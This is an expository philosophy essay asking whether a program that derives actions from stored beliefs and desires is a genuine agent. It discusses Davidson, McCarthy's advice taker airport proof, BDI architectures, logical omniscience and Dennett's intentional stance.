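# Whether Deriving the Consequences of Beliefs and Desires Is Enough for Genuine Agency

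## The question and its terms

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act. The standard account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, explains what an agent does by its beliefs and desires. For example, a woman comes home after dark and flips the switch by the door because she wants light in the room and believes that flipping the switch will bring it. Her belief and desire explain why she moved her hand and show that moving it made sense from her point of view. Computer scientists have built programs on the same plan. These programs store some statements about how things are and others about how things are to be, then work out what follows and carry out the result. Philosophers disagree about whether such a program acts and understands, or whether a mind needs something more.

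### Belief, desire and direction of fit

A belief is a state that represents how things are, and it should change to fit the world. A desire represents how things are to be, and it moves its holder to change the world to fit it. Suppose a woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will turn it on. If the room stays dark, she should give up that belief. She still wants light, so she goes to the cupboard for a new bulb.

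Philosophers call this contrast direction of fit. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 described a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might contain exactly the same words, but if the purchases don't match the man's list, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list.

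In 1994, Michael Smith tried to replace the picture with a definition. As Sobel and Copp (2001) explain in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Smith held that a belief that p tends to go out of existence when its holder has a perception with the content that not p, while a desire that p tends to endure despite that perception and disposes its holder to bring p about. This definition would be convenient for anyone studying machines because it mentions only what a state does, which a programmer could check.

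Sobel and Copp doubt that this definition works. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. She would give up that belief only if she took the appearance to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate seems to be another belief, so the definition relies on the notion it is meant to explain. The definition also has trouble with desires, since a fair-weather fan really does want her team to win but stops wanting this once the team starts losing. Some philosophers prefer a normative version, on which a belief *ought* to give way, but they still have to say what it ought to give way to, and their answer may be circular in the same way.

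These objections count against using direction of fit to reduce belief and desire to something simpler. They are much weaker against using it to distinguish the two for people who already have both concepts, and most of the argument about agency requires only that distinction. But they do make it harder to claim that a computer's data store holds beliefs because of how its entries are added and removed. Naming the file "beliefs" doesn't show that it holds any, and if Sobel and Copp are right, neither does a simple test of what makes the entries disappear.

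### The practical syllogism

A practical syllogism is a piece of reasoning that starts from a goal and a belief about how to reach it, and concludes in an action. In a very short example from Aristotle's *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, appetite supplies the wish to drink, perception or thought supplies "this is drink", and the creature drinks at once. In a longer one, a man needs a covering and a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he makes a coat. If the coat requires B first, and B requires A, he starts by getting A. Aristotle compares this to theoretical reasoning, in which someone who holds two premises together sees the conclusion immediately. In practical reasoning the conclusion is an action, which follows if nothing prevents it.

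The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) argues that Aristotle was explaining what sets any animal in motion, even insects, and that he used the syllogism as an analogy for how perceiving a desired object triggers movement. It notes that other scholars disagree, and it is also natural to read Aristotle as describing how people deliberate. If the analogy reading is correct, a creature could fit his description without deriving anything, and he gives less support than he seems to for the idea that acting is drawing a conclusion.

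### Davidson's account

Donald Davidson gave the belief-desire account its modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his view, when someone acts for a reason, a belief and a desire cause the action and show why it seemed reasonable to her. He called this pair a primary reason. Strictly, it consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, but also duties, social conventions and passing whims. A person can have a pro attitude towards an action without ever thinking it worth doing, such as a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint.

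A primary reason explains an action only under a description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are descriptions of a single action. His wanting light explains why he flipped the switch, but it gives him no reason to alert the prowler. Alerting the prowler still counts as something he did, because the event was intentional under another description.

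The causal part of the account concerns what it means to act because of a reason. A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose someone poisons Charles, wanting to save him pain and also wanting him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of the poisoning. To say that the poisoner acted on one of them, we need a further link between that motive and the act, and Davidson argued that causation is the only promising candidate. Many of his contemporaries thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

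One objection was that causes require laws, and nobody knows any strict law connecting wants with actions. Davidson replied that anyone who sees a rock hit a window can know that it broke the glass, without being able to predict which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it need not be stated in terms of rocks and windows, or of reasons and actions. He also rejected the worry that a person whose actions have causes is their helpless victim. Some causes are states of the person, and when those states are also her reasons, the result is her own intentional action. A defender of machine agency can likewise argue that a program's behaviour having a cause doesn't show that the program failed to act.

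This approach has a well-known gap, though. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of a second man on his rope and forms the intention to loosen his hold. The intention so unnerves him that his grip slips. The right mental state caused the right movement, but his letting go was not an action. The mental state therefore has to cause the movement in the right way, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, specifying that way has been the most persistent problem for the approach. Davidson never claimed to have closed the gap. In a footnote to the 1963 paper, he denies that his two conditions jointly define acting for a reason, and he later concluded that nobody could analyse the freedom to act without appealing to intention.

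### The sufficiency claim

A deductive agent is a system that stores beliefs and desires as sentences or formulas, derives their consequences by formal rules and acts on what it derives. The sufficiency claim is that being a deductive agent is enough for genuine agency and for understanding. Genuine agency means acting in one's own right, rather than behaving in a way that others find useful to describe as action.

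This goes well beyond Davidson, who offered no sufficient conditions. It may also draw on something he lacked, since a deductive agent's desire leads to movement through an inference whose conclusion is that movement, whereas the climber's intention worked by shaking his nerves. Perhaps such an inference is the right way for a desire to cause an action, or part of it, though a hardware fault could presumably still reproduce the climber's case in a machine.

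The claim is about what is sufficient for agency and leaves open what is necessary. Many familiar objections bear only on necessity. For example, philosophers who stress skilled activity point to jazz improvisers and practised drivers, who respond to what is in front of them without reasoning their way to each movement. If such people act without consulting any inner representations, then some agents are not deducers. Refuting the sufficiency claim requires a system that derives and acts as the definition requires but is not an agent or does not understand.

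The answer also depends largely on what counts as "genuine" agency. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. On his view, ascribing mental states to a system is appropriate when doing so predicts its behaviour well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view presents no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in artificial systems. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who also require the right internal states with the right content, and on their view it is far from obvious whether artificial systems can have such agency.

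The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear has argued most directly for the opposing view, that the mind is restless and keeps making meaning beyond what its beliefs and desires imply.

### Three grades of agency

People who argue about whether a machine is an agent often mean different things by "agent". One says that the program never chose its goals, and another answers that it found a new route when the old one was blocked. Both can be right, so we need to distinguish at least three grades of agency.

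Goal-directed behaviour is the most modest form of agency. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry places a spider's movements here, above involuntary behaviour and below intentional action. The newer entry describes a 2009 account of "minimal agency" by Barandiaran and colleagues that extends to bacteria. They define an agent as a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its exchanges with them to keep itself in existence. It does not need an internal representation of a goal. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that philosophers who begin from human intentional action find it hard to give any positive account of these simpler cases.

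Davidson described action for reasons. The agent has beliefs and desires and can use their contents as premises, as the woman at the switch does.

Self-government also requires that the agent can question its own ends. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they have desires about their desires. They want to be moved by some of their motives and not by others. He called someone who lacks this concern a wanton. A wanton may be clever and deliberate carefully about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires moves him to act. Michael Bratman explains self-government in terms of long-standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons. These policies give a person's life coherence over time, and she can re-examine them.

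The grades of agency do not necessarily build on one another. Barandiaran and colleagues require a metabolism even for minimal agency, so on their account bacteria qualify but present artificial systems do not. The definition of acting for reasons does not mention metabolism, so a deductive agent might conceivably act for reasons, which sounds harder, without having minimal agency.

As for self-government, the definition of a deductive agent requires only that the system work out what its desires call for, and a wanton can do that. A programmer could add formulas about which desires to have, but it is disputed whether the system would then be questioning its ends or would just have one more end that it never questioned. Alfred Mele defends the standard theory by arguing that it is meant to explain intentional action, so it does not fail if autonomy and other refined forms of agency have to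 be explained separately. List (2026), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, similarly makes intentional agency the first of three conditions for free will, adding alternative possibilities and causal control. A defender of the sufficiency claim therefore has to say which grade of agency she means. The claim is at least plausible on its face if she means action for reasons, but it needs a good deal more argument if she means self-government.

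Understanding differs from all three grades of agency because it is a grasp of something rather than a way of doing something. A spectator can understand every move in a chess game without making one, and the woman at the switch acts for a reason even if she knows nothing about circuits. But to act for that reason, she has to grasp at least that the switch works the light. If a system's formula for that fact meant nothing to the system, it would lack understanding. Arguably it would also lack the belief, in which case it would not be acting for a reason.

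### Deduction and computation

In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Computation is any rule-governed transformation of one set of symbols or numbers into another. It includes mechanical deduction, but also much that is not deduction, such as weighing probabilities.

A weather example that Davidson adapted from Carl Hempel shows why the difference matters. The example has two rules: if the barometer falls, it almost certainly will rain, and if the sky is red at night, it almost certainly won't. On an evening with both signs, straightforward deduction gives contradictory conclusions. The remedy is to treat each rule as describing how strongly some evidence supports a prediction, and then to ask what all the evidence supports together.

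Given numbers, a program can do this mechanically. Suppose that 30% of days are wet, and that the barometer falls before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. The probability of rain after a falling barometer is then 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. Suppose also that a red sky comes before 20% of wet days and 60% of dry ones, independently of the barometer within each group. The probability of rain after both signs is 0.048/(0.048 + 0.084), or about 36%. The added evidence reverses the forecast, whereas a valid deductive argument stays valid however many premises one adds.

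The figure of 36% follows deductively from the numbers, but it does not follow that tomorrow will be dry. A system that leaves the umbrella at home because of that figure acts on something its premises do not guarantee.

Davidson came to think that reasons for action work the way evidence does. In 1963 he held that one can always construct a syllogism from a suitable belief and desire to show that the action has something to be said for it, though he added that such a syllogism gives a single reason and cannot represent the weighing of several. A few years later he gave up the view that a person's reasons relate deductively to what she does. Anscombe had denied all along that the practical syllogism is deductive. If they are right, their views are a problem for the deductive agent as a model of practical thought, but not yet for a machine that weighs its reasons by rule.

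That second kind of machine is now more familiar. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It computes the probability of each possible next fragment of a text and writes by selecting among these fragments. A language agent is a large language model with added memory, tools and a loop that lets it plan and act.

A language agent computes at every step, but only some of what it does, if any, is deduction. An argument that nobody can deduce what to do from beliefs and desires therefore hardly applies to it. An argument that no computation could give symbols a meaning for the system that handles them would, if sound, count against a language agent as much as against a theorem prover. Davidson's restriction is harder to apply. He held that only human beings have beliefs and desires in the full sense, because having them requires competence in a language. Whether that still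 excludes machines depends on whether a language model's fluency amounts to competence.

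## How a deductive agent gets from beliefs and desires to action

In 1958 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the advice taker, a program that would decide what to do by logical deduction. He published the proposal the next year as *Programs with Common Sense*. A user could change the program's behaviour by telling it facts in a formal language, without rewriting its code. McCarthy held that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. Nobody had built the advice taker when he presented it, but he worked through one detailed example to show how it would operate.

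### The airport example

A man is at his desk at home. His car is at home too, and he wants to go to the airport. McCarthy gave the program roughly these premises, where a comma means "and" and an arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right".

```
 1  at(I, desk)
 2  at(desk, home)
 3  at(car, home)
 4  at(home, county)
 5  at(airport, county)
 6  walkable(home)
 7  drivable(county)
 8  want(at(I, airport))

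 9  at(x,y), at(y,z) → at(x,z)
10  at(I,a), at(a,p), at(b,p), walkable(p)
       → can(go(a,b,walking))
11  at(I,car), at(car,a), at(a,p), at(b,p), drivable(p)
       → can(go(a,b,driving))
12  did(go(x,y,z)) → at(I,y)
13  (x → can(y)), (did(y) → z) → canachult(x,y,z)
14  canachult(x,y,z), canachult(z,u,v)
       → canachult(x, prog(y,u), v)
15  x, canachult(x, prog(y,z), w), want(w) → do(y)
```

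Lines 1 to 7 are beliefs about where things are and how one can get around. Line 8 is the only desire. Line 10 lets the man walk between any two spots in a walkable area, and line 11 lets him drive across a drivable one if he is in the car. Line 12 is the rule that going somewhere puts him there. The term `canachult` is short for "can achieve ultimately". It means that when x holds, he can do y, which ends in z. Line 14 combines two such steps into a program, `prog`, that carries them out in order.

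The proof runs as follows, with the lines each step uses on the right.

```
a  at(I,desk) → can(go(desk,car,walking))          2, 3, 6, 10
b  did(go(desk,car,walking)) → at(I,car)           12
c  canachult(at(I,desk), go(desk,car,walking),
             at(I,car))                            a, b, 13
d  at(I,car) → can(go(home,airport,driving))       3, 4, 5, 7, 11
e  did(go(home,airport,driving)) → at(I,airport)   12
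f  canachult(at(I,car), go(home,airport,driving),
             at(I,airport))                        d, e, 13
g  canachult(at(I,desk), prog(W,D),
             at(I,airport))                        c, f, 14
   where W = go(desk,car,walking)
     and D = go(home,airport,driving)
h  do(go(desk,car,walking))                        1, 8, g, 15
```

Up to step g, the program has only derived what would happen if the man did certain things. It uses the desire only in the last step, where line 15 turns a description of a workable plan into an instruction to begin it. McCarthy wrote that "the deduction of the last proposition initiates action". The conclusion of Aristotle's syllogism is an action, whereas the program's conclusion is a sentence, and the machine moves because its builder made it move whenever it derives a sentence of that form.

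Step d also assumes that the car will still be at home when the man reaches it. The premises don't guarantee this, and attempts to add that guarantee led to the frame problem.

### Bar-Hillel's objections

McCarthy presented the paper at a symposium in Teddington, England, where the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, said it belonged in a proposed "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". Bar-Hillel first objected to line 9, arguing that if "at" means being in the immediate neighbourhood of something, a chain of neighbours would put everything next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he had chosen "at" only as a convenient label for the relation between a place and a part of that place. About forty years later, Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues sided with Bar-Hillel in *Getting to the Airport*, because a man who sits at his desk does not occupy a part of it. McCarthy's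 conclusion does not depend on line 9, since the proof above never uses it.

Bar-Hillel considered another objection decisive. McCarthy had said that a machine as good as a human at finding its way around would already have almost all of these premises in memory. Bar-Hillel asked how it would pick them out from millions of others. Instead of answering this, McCarthy explained that he had meant to rule out premises such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport", because a thousand known places make almost half a million pairs and nobody remembers a sentence for each. Lifschitz and colleagues admitted that their field had about as little to say about how to find the relevant premises as it had in 1959.

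Bar-Hillel also found it incredible that "Walk from your desk to your car!" could follow from these premises by sound deduction. The man might find it cheaper to call a taxi, or he might cancel his flight. McCarthy replied that the model was deliberately simple. The logic was supposed to be faultless even though nobody could guarantee the premises, and the program was supposed to derive only the instruction to walk to the car, not the man's arrival at the airport. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he thought the simple one already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them would make the complexity easy to add.

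This reply doesn't really deal with the taxi, because a more realistic model makes that problem worse. Suppose we add premises that the man can walk to his front gate and take a taxi from there. Line 15 applies to both plans, so the program now derives both `do(go(desk,car,walking))` and `do(go(desk,gate,walking))`. He can't do both at once, and nothing in the premises favours either.

Lifschitz and colleagues trace the trouble to the idea that a plan is a consequence of the problem it solves. If 5 solves an equation, we can deduce from the equation that x is 5 only if there are no other solutions, but we can still check that 5 satisfies it. Similarly, a program can prove that a given plan would reach the goal, and this may be true of several plans. They produced McCarthy's two-step plan on this basis, using a later formal language and a program called the causal calculator. McCarthy and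 Hayes (1969) had already described a similar aim in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. Their program would decide what to do by inferring that "a certain strategy will achieve its assigned goal", which is a claim about the strategy and not yet an instruction to follow it.

A programmer could try to repair line 15 by adding a condition that no other plan is better. But the machine would then have to compare all its plans before acting, and repeat the comparison whenever it learned something new.

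### Why limited reasoners need intentions

Michael Bratman argued that people escape this predicament by forming intentions. An intention is a settled commitment to a course of action, and it limits further deliberation. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned his account into a design for artificial agents.

Their argument starts from the fact that thinking takes time. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, an agent chooses whichever available action has the best expected result given her beliefs and desires. An agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps work this out afresh at every instant, but a real agent can't, and the longer she deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine her assumptions. Most planning programs of the period had a related weakness because they built a complete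 plan on the assumption that nothing would change before they carried it out.

Suppose a woman has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon. She no longer needs to ask how best to use her afternoon. She can work out how to get to the meeting, ignore invitations that would keep her from it, and plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. Her intention gives her a definite problem to solve and fewer options to weigh.

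Intentions can do this only if they meet certain demands. They should be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, so that she could carry them all out if her beliefs are true. They should be fairly stable, because a plan she reconsiders every few minutes saves her no effort. And they should be partial, since she can't foresee the details. She may decide to buy a book on the way home and leave open whether to pay by cash or card. If she then spends all her cash at lunch, she can still carry out this plan, but she couldn't have carried out a plan to pay with cash. She has to fill in the missing steps in time, though, or she will reach the till with no way to pay.

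She isn't under the same pressure to make her desires consistent. She can want to attend the meeting and also want to spend the afternoon at the beach without being confused or having anything to correct. But if she intends to do both, she has to change at least one of those intentions. That is a good reason to treat an intention as more than a strong desire. It also changes the two-plan problem in the airport example. Once the man can form intentions, either plan will do, provided he settles on one and stops looking.

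### The BDI cycle

A BDI agent is a program built around explicit stores of beliefs, desires and intentions. Designs vary, but the program repeats a cycle roughly like the following, which puts the components of Bratman and colleagues' design in a simple order.

```
repeat
    beliefs    := update(beliefs, sensor_reports)
    options    := means(intentions, beliefs, plan_library)
                  + opportunities(beliefs, desires)
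    surviving  := options compatible with intentions and beliefs
    intentions := intentions + choose(surviving, beliefs, desires)
    execute the next step of an intention
    for each intention that the agent believes achieved or
        impossible, or that an important new option conflicts with:
            intentions := reconsider(intentions, beliefs, desires)
```

Bratman and colleagues illustrate their design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Its first job is to fix a terminal with a faulty display. Picture tubes often burn out, so Rosie plans to replace the tube and brings a new one. When it arrives, its sensors show that someone has simply turned the contrast down, and it updates its beliefs. Turning the contrast back up is now one of its options. This conflicts with the intention to replace the tube, so the compatibility filter, which removes options that don't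 fit existing plans, would ordinarily discard it.

If the filter had no exceptions, Rosie would fit an expensive tube to a terminal that doesn't need one. The design therefore includes an override, a list of conditions under which an option deserves attention even though it conflicts with a plan. The chance to save a costly part might be one such condition. Because of the override, Rosie reconsiders the old intention, drops it, and turns up the contrast. In the 1988 design the override runs alongside the filter, though in the listing it runs at the end of the cycle.

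Reconsidering isn't always worth the time. In another version of the story, Rosie finds that the old tube can be repaired, works through a complicated comparison of repair and replacement, and settles on repair. Repair is slightly better, but Rosie would have done better overall by fitting the new tube and moving on to the next job. In a third version, there is a spare tube on site that is slightly better than the one Rosie brought, and Rosie ignores it. That is the right policy if comparing the tubes would have delayed more important work, but the wrong one if the comparison would have been quick and easy.

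Bratman and colleagues say that no architecture can guarantee that an override will trigger deliberation only when it will lead to a worthwhile change. They add that such a guarantee would make the deliberation pointless, because the agent might as well adopt the new option immediately. The designer has to settle for a rule that does well on average. Rosie will waste more time if she makes it quicker to reconsider, and miss more opportunities if she makes it slower. How much a limited agent should compute, and when, became a topic in its own right, and Schut and Wooldridge review three approaches to it in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*.

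The program can do much of this cycle by deduction. It can deduce what follows from a sensor report, that a plan would reach a goal, or that two plans conflict. The `choose` step is different, because the beliefs and desires don't already imply which of the surviving options to pick. Thomason (2016) makes a similar point in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* about deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It supports deductions but covers only a small part of practical reasoning, which also involves planning, selecting, committing and carrying out. `choose` can still follow a formal rule, such as "take the cheapest option". So anyone defending the sufficiency claim with a BDI agent in mind should probably read "derives by formal rules" broadly enough to include rules of choice.

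### Commitment as a set of axioms

Alongside the programs, researchers developed logics that describe how an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions ought to fit together. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque offered their principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action. They defined intention in terms of goals and conditions on when the agent may drop them. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff instead gave intention equal standing with belief and desire and denied that it reduces to them.

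This let them compare different policies for giving up an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it stops believing success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only as long as it still has the goal. If the airport closed for good while McCarthy's man was driving there, he would turn back on hearing the news if he were single-minded, but drive on if he were blindly committed.

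Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. The blindly committed driver can't give up his intention until he believes he has reached the airport, so he will eventually believe he has arrived, whether or not he has. To conclude that he actually arrives, they have to add an assumption that his beliefs are true, which they admit is often hard for real agents to meet. They also point out that these theorems hold whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions, and they then prove a more useful one about agents that do only what they intend and keep the relevant beliefs as they act.

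The step from intention to movement is also an axiom. If an agent intends to perform a simple action now, it does so, or at least tries to. This guarantees that the attempt accompanies the intention, but not that the intention causes the attempt. Davidson needed that causal link, in the right form, to distinguish an action from the slip of his unnerved climber. A program can supply the link, but through the way it runs rather than through the logic.

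### Believing every theorem

These logics model belief using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. An agent believes something if it is true in every world compatible with what she believes. If she has no idea whether it is raining in Oslo, some of these worlds have rain there and others don't. If she is sure it is raining there, they all do.

Anything that follows from her beliefs is also true in all of those worlds, so she believes that too. Someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic therefore believes every theorem. She would know without calculating that 8,633 is 89 times 97, and nobody who accepted the axioms of a branch of mathematics would learn a new theorem from a proof. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the problem of logical omniscience.

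In Rao and Georgeff's system, an agent believes every logically valid formula, and if she believes p and believes that p implies q, she also believes q. The same rules apply to her goals and intentions, so she intends every logical truth, such as that it will either rain tomorrow or not. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge the problem and mention a different semantics that would relieve part of it, but they keep the traditional one.

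Logical omniscience is particularly awkward for a theory of intention. Bratman argues that agents need intentions because they can't compute everything in time, but the logic that formalises his theory describes an agent that has already drawn every conclusion. This is mainly a fault in how the logic describes agents. An actual program stores a finite number of sentences and derives a finite number more, and McCarthy asked only for a range of *immediate* consequences. He didn't say exactly which consequences count as immediate, so a builder has to decide where the program should stop, which the rules of deduction don't determine.

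### Intending the pain

A similar problem arises for intention, and the usual example is a visit to the dentist. A woman intends to have a tooth filled and believes a filling always hurts. If she intended everything she believes will follow from carrying out her intentions, she would intend to be in pain.

This is plainly wrong, and Bratman's account of what intentions do helps to explain why. If she intended the pain, she would have to plan for it. She would turn down the anaesthetic as incompatible with her plans, and if the drilling were painless she would look for some other way to get hurt. In fact she only expects the pain and puts up with it, and would be delighted to avoid it.

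Cohen and Levesque aim to show how an agent can foresee side effects without intending all of them. They hold that intention requires persistence. To intend something, she must be disposed to keep it as a goal until she believes either that she has achieved it or that it is impossible. The patient is disposed to keep the filling as a goal in this way, but she would drop the pain as a goal as soon as she heard of a painless method.

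That solution works as long as she might change her mind about whether fillings hurt. Rao and Georgeff wanted one that would hold even if she will always believe they do. They also objected that in Cohen and Levesque's system, the worlds that represent an agent's goals must all be worlds she considers possible, so her goals include everything she believes is inevitable, such as the earth being round.

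In their own system, each world is a tree with one past and many branching futures, which represent the choices still open to the agent. Cutting away the branches she doesn't want leaves a smaller tree that represents her goals. Cutting away those she hasn't committed to leaves a still smaller tree that represents her intentions. They require every belief tree to contain a goal tree, and every goal tree to contain an intention tree, which ensures that she intends only what she believes she can bring about.

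There may also be goal trees and intention trees that don't come from any belief tree. Suppose a dental patient has two intention trees. One comes from a world she believes possible, and in it the dentist fills her tooth and it hurts. The other doesn't come from any belief tree, and in it he fills her tooth and it doesn't hurt. She intends only what is true in both trees, so she intends the filling but not the pain. She still believes the pain is inevitable, because the painless tree is not among her belief trees.

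The construction blocks the unwanted inference but does little to explain why the patient intends the filling and not the pain. Rao and Georgeff prove that their logic allows an agent to intend the filling without intending the pain, but it equally allows an agent to intend both. Which of these the patient does depends on whether the modeller gives her a tree in which she has the filling without pain. She needs that tree because she wants a healthy tooth and dislikes being hurt, but we supply that reason.

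A smaller version of the problem also remains, because intentions in this system still include whatever follows from them by logic alone. If the dentist fills the tooth, then he either fills the tooth or sets fire to the surgery. So the patient who intends the filling also intends that he do one or the other. This is harmless if the program never acts on it, but no one would recognise it as her intention.

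### What the programmer supplies

All these designs start from material that someone has already prepared. McCarthy chose the word "at" and decided that homes are walkable and counties drivable. When Lifschitz and colleagues rebuilt the example, they had to decide that "desk" would mean the area around the desk. They also added a premise that the car is too big to fit into that area, which helps explain why the man can't drive straight from the airport to his desk. People know this without being told, but the program had to be given the premise and couldn't detect what its vocabulary had left out. The relevant premises were also selected by hand.

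The desires also come from outside. McCarthy wrote `want(at(I, airport))` into the premises, and when he and Hayes restated the project ten years later, they referred to the program's "assigned" goal. In the cycle above, the program assigns new values to `beliefs` and `intentions` but only reads `desires`.

Most BDI agents also depend on a plan library, a set of ready-made recipes for achieving particular results under particular conditions. One of Rosie's recipes might be that replacing the tube will fix a blank display if a new tube is available. Bratman and colleagues suggest treating these recipes as some of the agent's beliefs, but in practice they usually contain a good deal of the designer's practical reasoning. An agent doesn't need a plan library if it builds its plans from descriptions of single actions, as McCarthy's does in lines 10 to 12, but someone still has to describe the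 actions. In some recent designs, a language model proposes the plans instead.

The designer also decides which events should make the agent reconsider. Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the agent might eventually adjust this itself, becoming harder to interrupt if it spends too much time on fruitless deliberation and easier to interrupt if it misses too many opportunities. The agent would then have some say in how it makes decisions, but it would still need a standard for how much wasted time is too much. In their design, the designer would presumably set that standard.

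## The case that nothing more is needed

McCarthy's program doesn't know what an airport is. It compares strings of characters, and the strings would match just as well if `at` and `walkable` meant something else, or nothing. Defenders of the sufficiency claim usually concede this at the start, but argue that a machine responding only to the shapes of its symbols can still do everything the symbols' meanings require.

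### Rules that preserve truth

*Syntax & Semantics of Formal Systems* (2010) describes a formal system as having basic symbols, rules for combining them into formulas, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. The rules don't refer to what the symbols mean. For example, one common rule lets a machine that has the formulas "p → q" and "p" write down "q". The machine can follow this rule by checking whether the characters to the left of the arrow match the other formula and, if they do, copying the characters on the right.

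If we interpret the symbols so that both starting formulas are true, then q must be true as well, whatever it is about. The machine uses only the symbols' shapes, yet it never derives a falsehood from truths. In 1930 Kurt Gödel published a proof that, in the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", a fixed set of rules like this is enough to derive everything that follows from any given premises.

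The philosophers Jerry Fodor and John Haugeland defended a theory of mind based on this fact. Haugeland traces it to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "but reckoning", though the idea caught on only after people had built electronic computers. In Fodor's version, which Crane (1990) summarises in *The Language of Thought*, a person who believes something literally has a sentence with that content written in her head. The sentence has a grammatical form as well as a meaning, and her brain responds to the form. This general approach, called the computational theory of mind, holds that thinking consists of transforming inner symbols by rules.

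The theory helps explain how, if reasons are causes, what a belief is *about* can affect a person's muscles, a problem that Davidson left unsolved. A belief about an airport can affect how someone moves, for example, even when the airport is miles away and exerts no force on their legs. Fodor can answer that the muscles respond to the form of an inner sentence, and that the rules keep its form matched to its meaning. The belief then has the effects that its content would make reasonable, although no part of the brain has to interpret that content.

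However, the computational theory does not explain how the symbols come to mean anything. The rules preserve truth under every interpretation, so we could replace `airport` with `x17` throughout McCarthy's premises and the proof would still be valid. Fodor therefore needs a separate account of what gives inner sentences their meaning. William Rapaport argues in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* that more symbol manipulation could supply that meaning. On his view, we understand one domain by modelling it in terms of another, and we must understand some domain in terms of itself to avoid an endless regress. John Searle's Chinese room argument is the best-known attempt to show that symbol manipulation can't produce understanding. Until someone settles that dispute, the computational theory supports only the conclusion that a deductive agent can act for reasons if its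 formulas mean something to it.

### Being predictable as an agent

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the thing's material. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That assumption fails if the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, and they then have to go back to physics. Someone taking the intentional stance works out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to further those desires, given those beliefs.

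To work out a system's beliefs, we start with the truths that it has had a chance to learn and that bear on its interests. A guest at a party could easily find out the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, but she normally has no belief about it because she doesn't care. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually includes true beliefs. For example, a man might believe there is a snake on the barstool, when there isn't, because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. We also begin by assuming that the system believes everything its beliefs imply, then lower our expectations as needed. This assumption, known as logical omniscience, is a serious fault in a logic meant to describe real agents, but it does less harm here because we need to work out only the few implications that affect what the system will do next.

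Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. He calls belief perfectly objective, though this account may seem to make it depend on the observer. He imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour particle by particle and have never thought of people as having beliefs. One of them competes with an Earthling, who overhears a woman on the telephone. Her husband tells her he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, after a vast calculation, but has no idea how the Earthling did it, because it has missed a pattern that exists in human behaviour.

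A deductive agent can pass this test, but Dennett gives it no special credit for its formulas. He thinks language misleads us into picturing all beliefs and desires as sentences in the head. A customer who asks for baked beans would be baffled if the waiter asked "How many?", because her desire was never that exact. Dennett is therefore an awkward ally for Fodor, who expects to find such sentences in the head.

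The test also applies widely. Dennett uses it even on a clam, which he says won't relax its grip until it is convinced the danger has passed. The test therefore covers goal-directed behaviour, but it covers action for reasons only if we accept that a clam's reasons and a person's differ in degree, not in kind. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the stance is also the best tool for explaining language models. That may well be true, but someone who thinks agency depends on what is inside a system can still ask why the best explanatory tool should settle whether the system is an agent.

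### List's three tests

Christian List tries to keep Dennett's method without making agency a matter of interpretation. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He compares this to a driving licence, which is good evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Physicists infer that gravity is real because they need it to explain what they observe. Similarly, if we need beliefs and goals to explain what a system does, we have evidence that it really has them.

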